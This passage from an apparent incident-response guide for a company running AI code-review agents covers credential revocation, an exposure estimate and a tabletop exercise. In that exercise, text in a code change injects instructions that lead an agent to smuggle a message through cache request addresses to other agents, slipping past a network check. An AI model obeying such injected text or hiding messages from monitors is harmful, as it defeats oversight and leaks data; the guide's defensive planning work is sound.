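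| Conditions for restart | Somebody has read the agent's full record and explained what happened. Fernhill has replaced the credentials, every check passes and a test alert reaches the on-call developer. The head of engineering approves, and reviews run one at a time for the first day. |

AI Investigations recommends revoking credentials before freezing the agent, because revocation stops the harm without touching the agent. Fernhill freezes first because its freeze is automatic and preserves the agent's memory. The on-call developer also keeps three lists that AI Investigations recommends: the actions taken, with times; everything the agent had access to; and open questions. The list of open questions helps when Fernhill writes to an outsider before it has all the facts.

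The Isle of Man's guidance suggests different containment steps for different types of incident. For a suspected prompt injection, it suggests blocking the hostile content and adding restrictions. It mentions revoking credentials only for other types. Fernhill revokes credentials in every incident, because the on-call developer may not know for hours which type it is.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

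Fernhill can estimate its exposure, the number of actions an agent may take before somebody stops it:

exposure = number of agents × actions per minute × (detection time + decision time + stopping time)

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute. An alert arrives after 10 minutes, a person needs 15 minutes to decide what to do, and stopping the agent takes another 5. By then, the agent has taken 600 actions in 30 minutes. An automatic pause removes the wait for a decision and shortens the stop to one minute.

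| Method | Minutes to detect, decide and stop | Actions by one agent | Actions by ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | 10 + 15 + 5 = 30 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Automatic pause | 10 + 0 + 1 = 11 | 220 | 2,200 |

With the automatic pause, detection takes 10 of the 11 minutes, so it is the next thing to improve. Detecting the problem in 5 minutes would reduce one agent's total to 120. Pausing by default is reasonable for Fernhill because a false alarm only delays a review. OpenAI now intends to do the same for serious alerts.

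The rate of 20 a minute is deliberately high. The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged two to three logged actions a minute as a group. But bursts can exceed the average, so Fernhill should measure its own agent's busiest minutes. It should also remember that a single action may start a program that does thousands of things.

The estimate counts the agent's actions but doesn't measure the harm they cause. Six hundred file reads may do no damage, while one published password can be serious. Fernhill's limit of one comment per review therefore gives it protection that a faster pause can't, because the limit applies however long the agent runs.

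### Why a token can outlive the agent

The posting program uses a token that GitHub issues to apps. The token expires after an hour, and Fernhill limits it to one repository and the permissions needed to post comments. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel the token, so GitHub will still accept requests from anyone who has a copy while it is valid.

Suppose Fernhill obtains the token at 14:00, when a review starts, and a copy leaks. The agent misbehaves from the start, and the automatic pause stops it at 14:11. The token still works for another 49 minutes. At 20 actions a minute, someone with the copy could take 980 more actions, over four times as many as the agent took. Fernhill can avoid most of this by requesting the token only after a maintainer has approved the comment, and revoking it as soon as the comment is posted.

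Revocation takes some preparation. GitHub (2020) introduced a command for revoking app installation tokens, the type Fernhill uses. GitHub also has a public service where anyone can report a leaked token, but *Token expiration and revocation* doesn't list installation tokens among those the service accepts. A responder who had practised only with that service could lose valuable minutes.

In an emergency, it is quicker to suspend the whole app, which blocks its access to Fernhill's repositories. According to GitHub, either the app's owner or the owner of the account where it is installed can suspend it, but only the side that suspended it can lift the suspension. Fernhill is both, so its plan should have the responder record which side they suspended it from.

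The deployment credential comes from AWS, Fernhill's cloud provider. AWS issues credentials for a role, which is a set of permissions that people or programs can take on. The credentials last an hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer chooses, and remain valid after the job that requested them ends. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that blocks all credentials issued up to about 30 seconds after somebody presses it. After that, anyone who can still request the role may get new ones.

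Fernhill's plan therefore denies the role all permissions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that this also affects credentials already issued, because AWS checks permissions at every request, though the change may need a few minutes to take effect. Both methods also lock out every legitimate user of the role. Fernhill has a separate role for deployment, so that a responder won't hesitate for fear of interrupting something else. It gives the on-call developer permission in advance to change that role.

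### An exercise that begins with a harmless alert

Fernhill tests both documents in a tabletop exercise, where staff talk through an invented incident without touching the real system. The exercise borrows its central problem from SANS, which describes alerts that fired over a weekend at too low a severity to page anyone. The head of engineering leads it and reveals one event at a time. In the scenario, a maintainer starts ten reviews on a Friday evening and goes home, hoping the drafts will be ready on Monday.

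| Time | What the staff learn | What the plan requires |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:10 | One agent has asked for a documentation page that does not exist. | Level 3: a ticket for Monday |
| Friday 18:25 | Two more agents have asked for missing pages. | Two more tickets |
| Friday 18:40 | A draft review contains a sentence from a different contributor's change. | Nothing, because the draft is waiting for approval and nobody has opened it |
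| Monday 09:00 | A maintainer reads the draft and notices the sentence. | Level 2: pause the affected run |

The first alert looks like a dead link. The response comes on Monday, 62 hours and 50 minutes later. By then the plan's instruction is useless, because all ten agents finished on Friday evening and the timer deleted their machines. The staff still have the logs but can no longer examine the machines.

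The head of engineering then explains that all the agents share a documentation cache, which lists the addresses they request and lets every run read the list. Text in one stranger's code change led an agent to put a message into the addresses it requested, and other agents read it there. The network check passed because no agent had reached a forbidden site. Fernhill had repeated, on a much smaller scale, the mistake OpenAI made with its own package service. The approval step did work, since no comment went out.

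Fernhill revises one line of each document.

| Document | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, network assumption | The test machine can reach only the package registry. The agent's machine can reach only the documentation cache and the model proxy. | The same, with an addition: nothing that one run sends to any of these services is readable by another run. |
| Response plan, level 3 | Something odd has happened that has an innocent explanation. The system opens a ticket for the next working day. | The same, with an addition: if it happens in a second run within 24 hours, it becomes level 2, and every run that shares a service with those two pauses. |

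The new assumption needs its own check, in which one test run leaves a marker in each service and another run looks for it. This check would fail immediately with the current cache, so Fernhill gives each run its own cache. Under the new level 3 rule, the system would have paused all ten agents at about 18:26 on Friday, while their machines still existed.

The rule will sometimes page a developer on a Friday evening because a popular documentation page has moved. Fernhill will accept these false alarms for three months and then count them. It also plans to repeat the exercise with a different developer on call and time how long it takes to suspend the app, deny the deployment role and list everything one token could reach.
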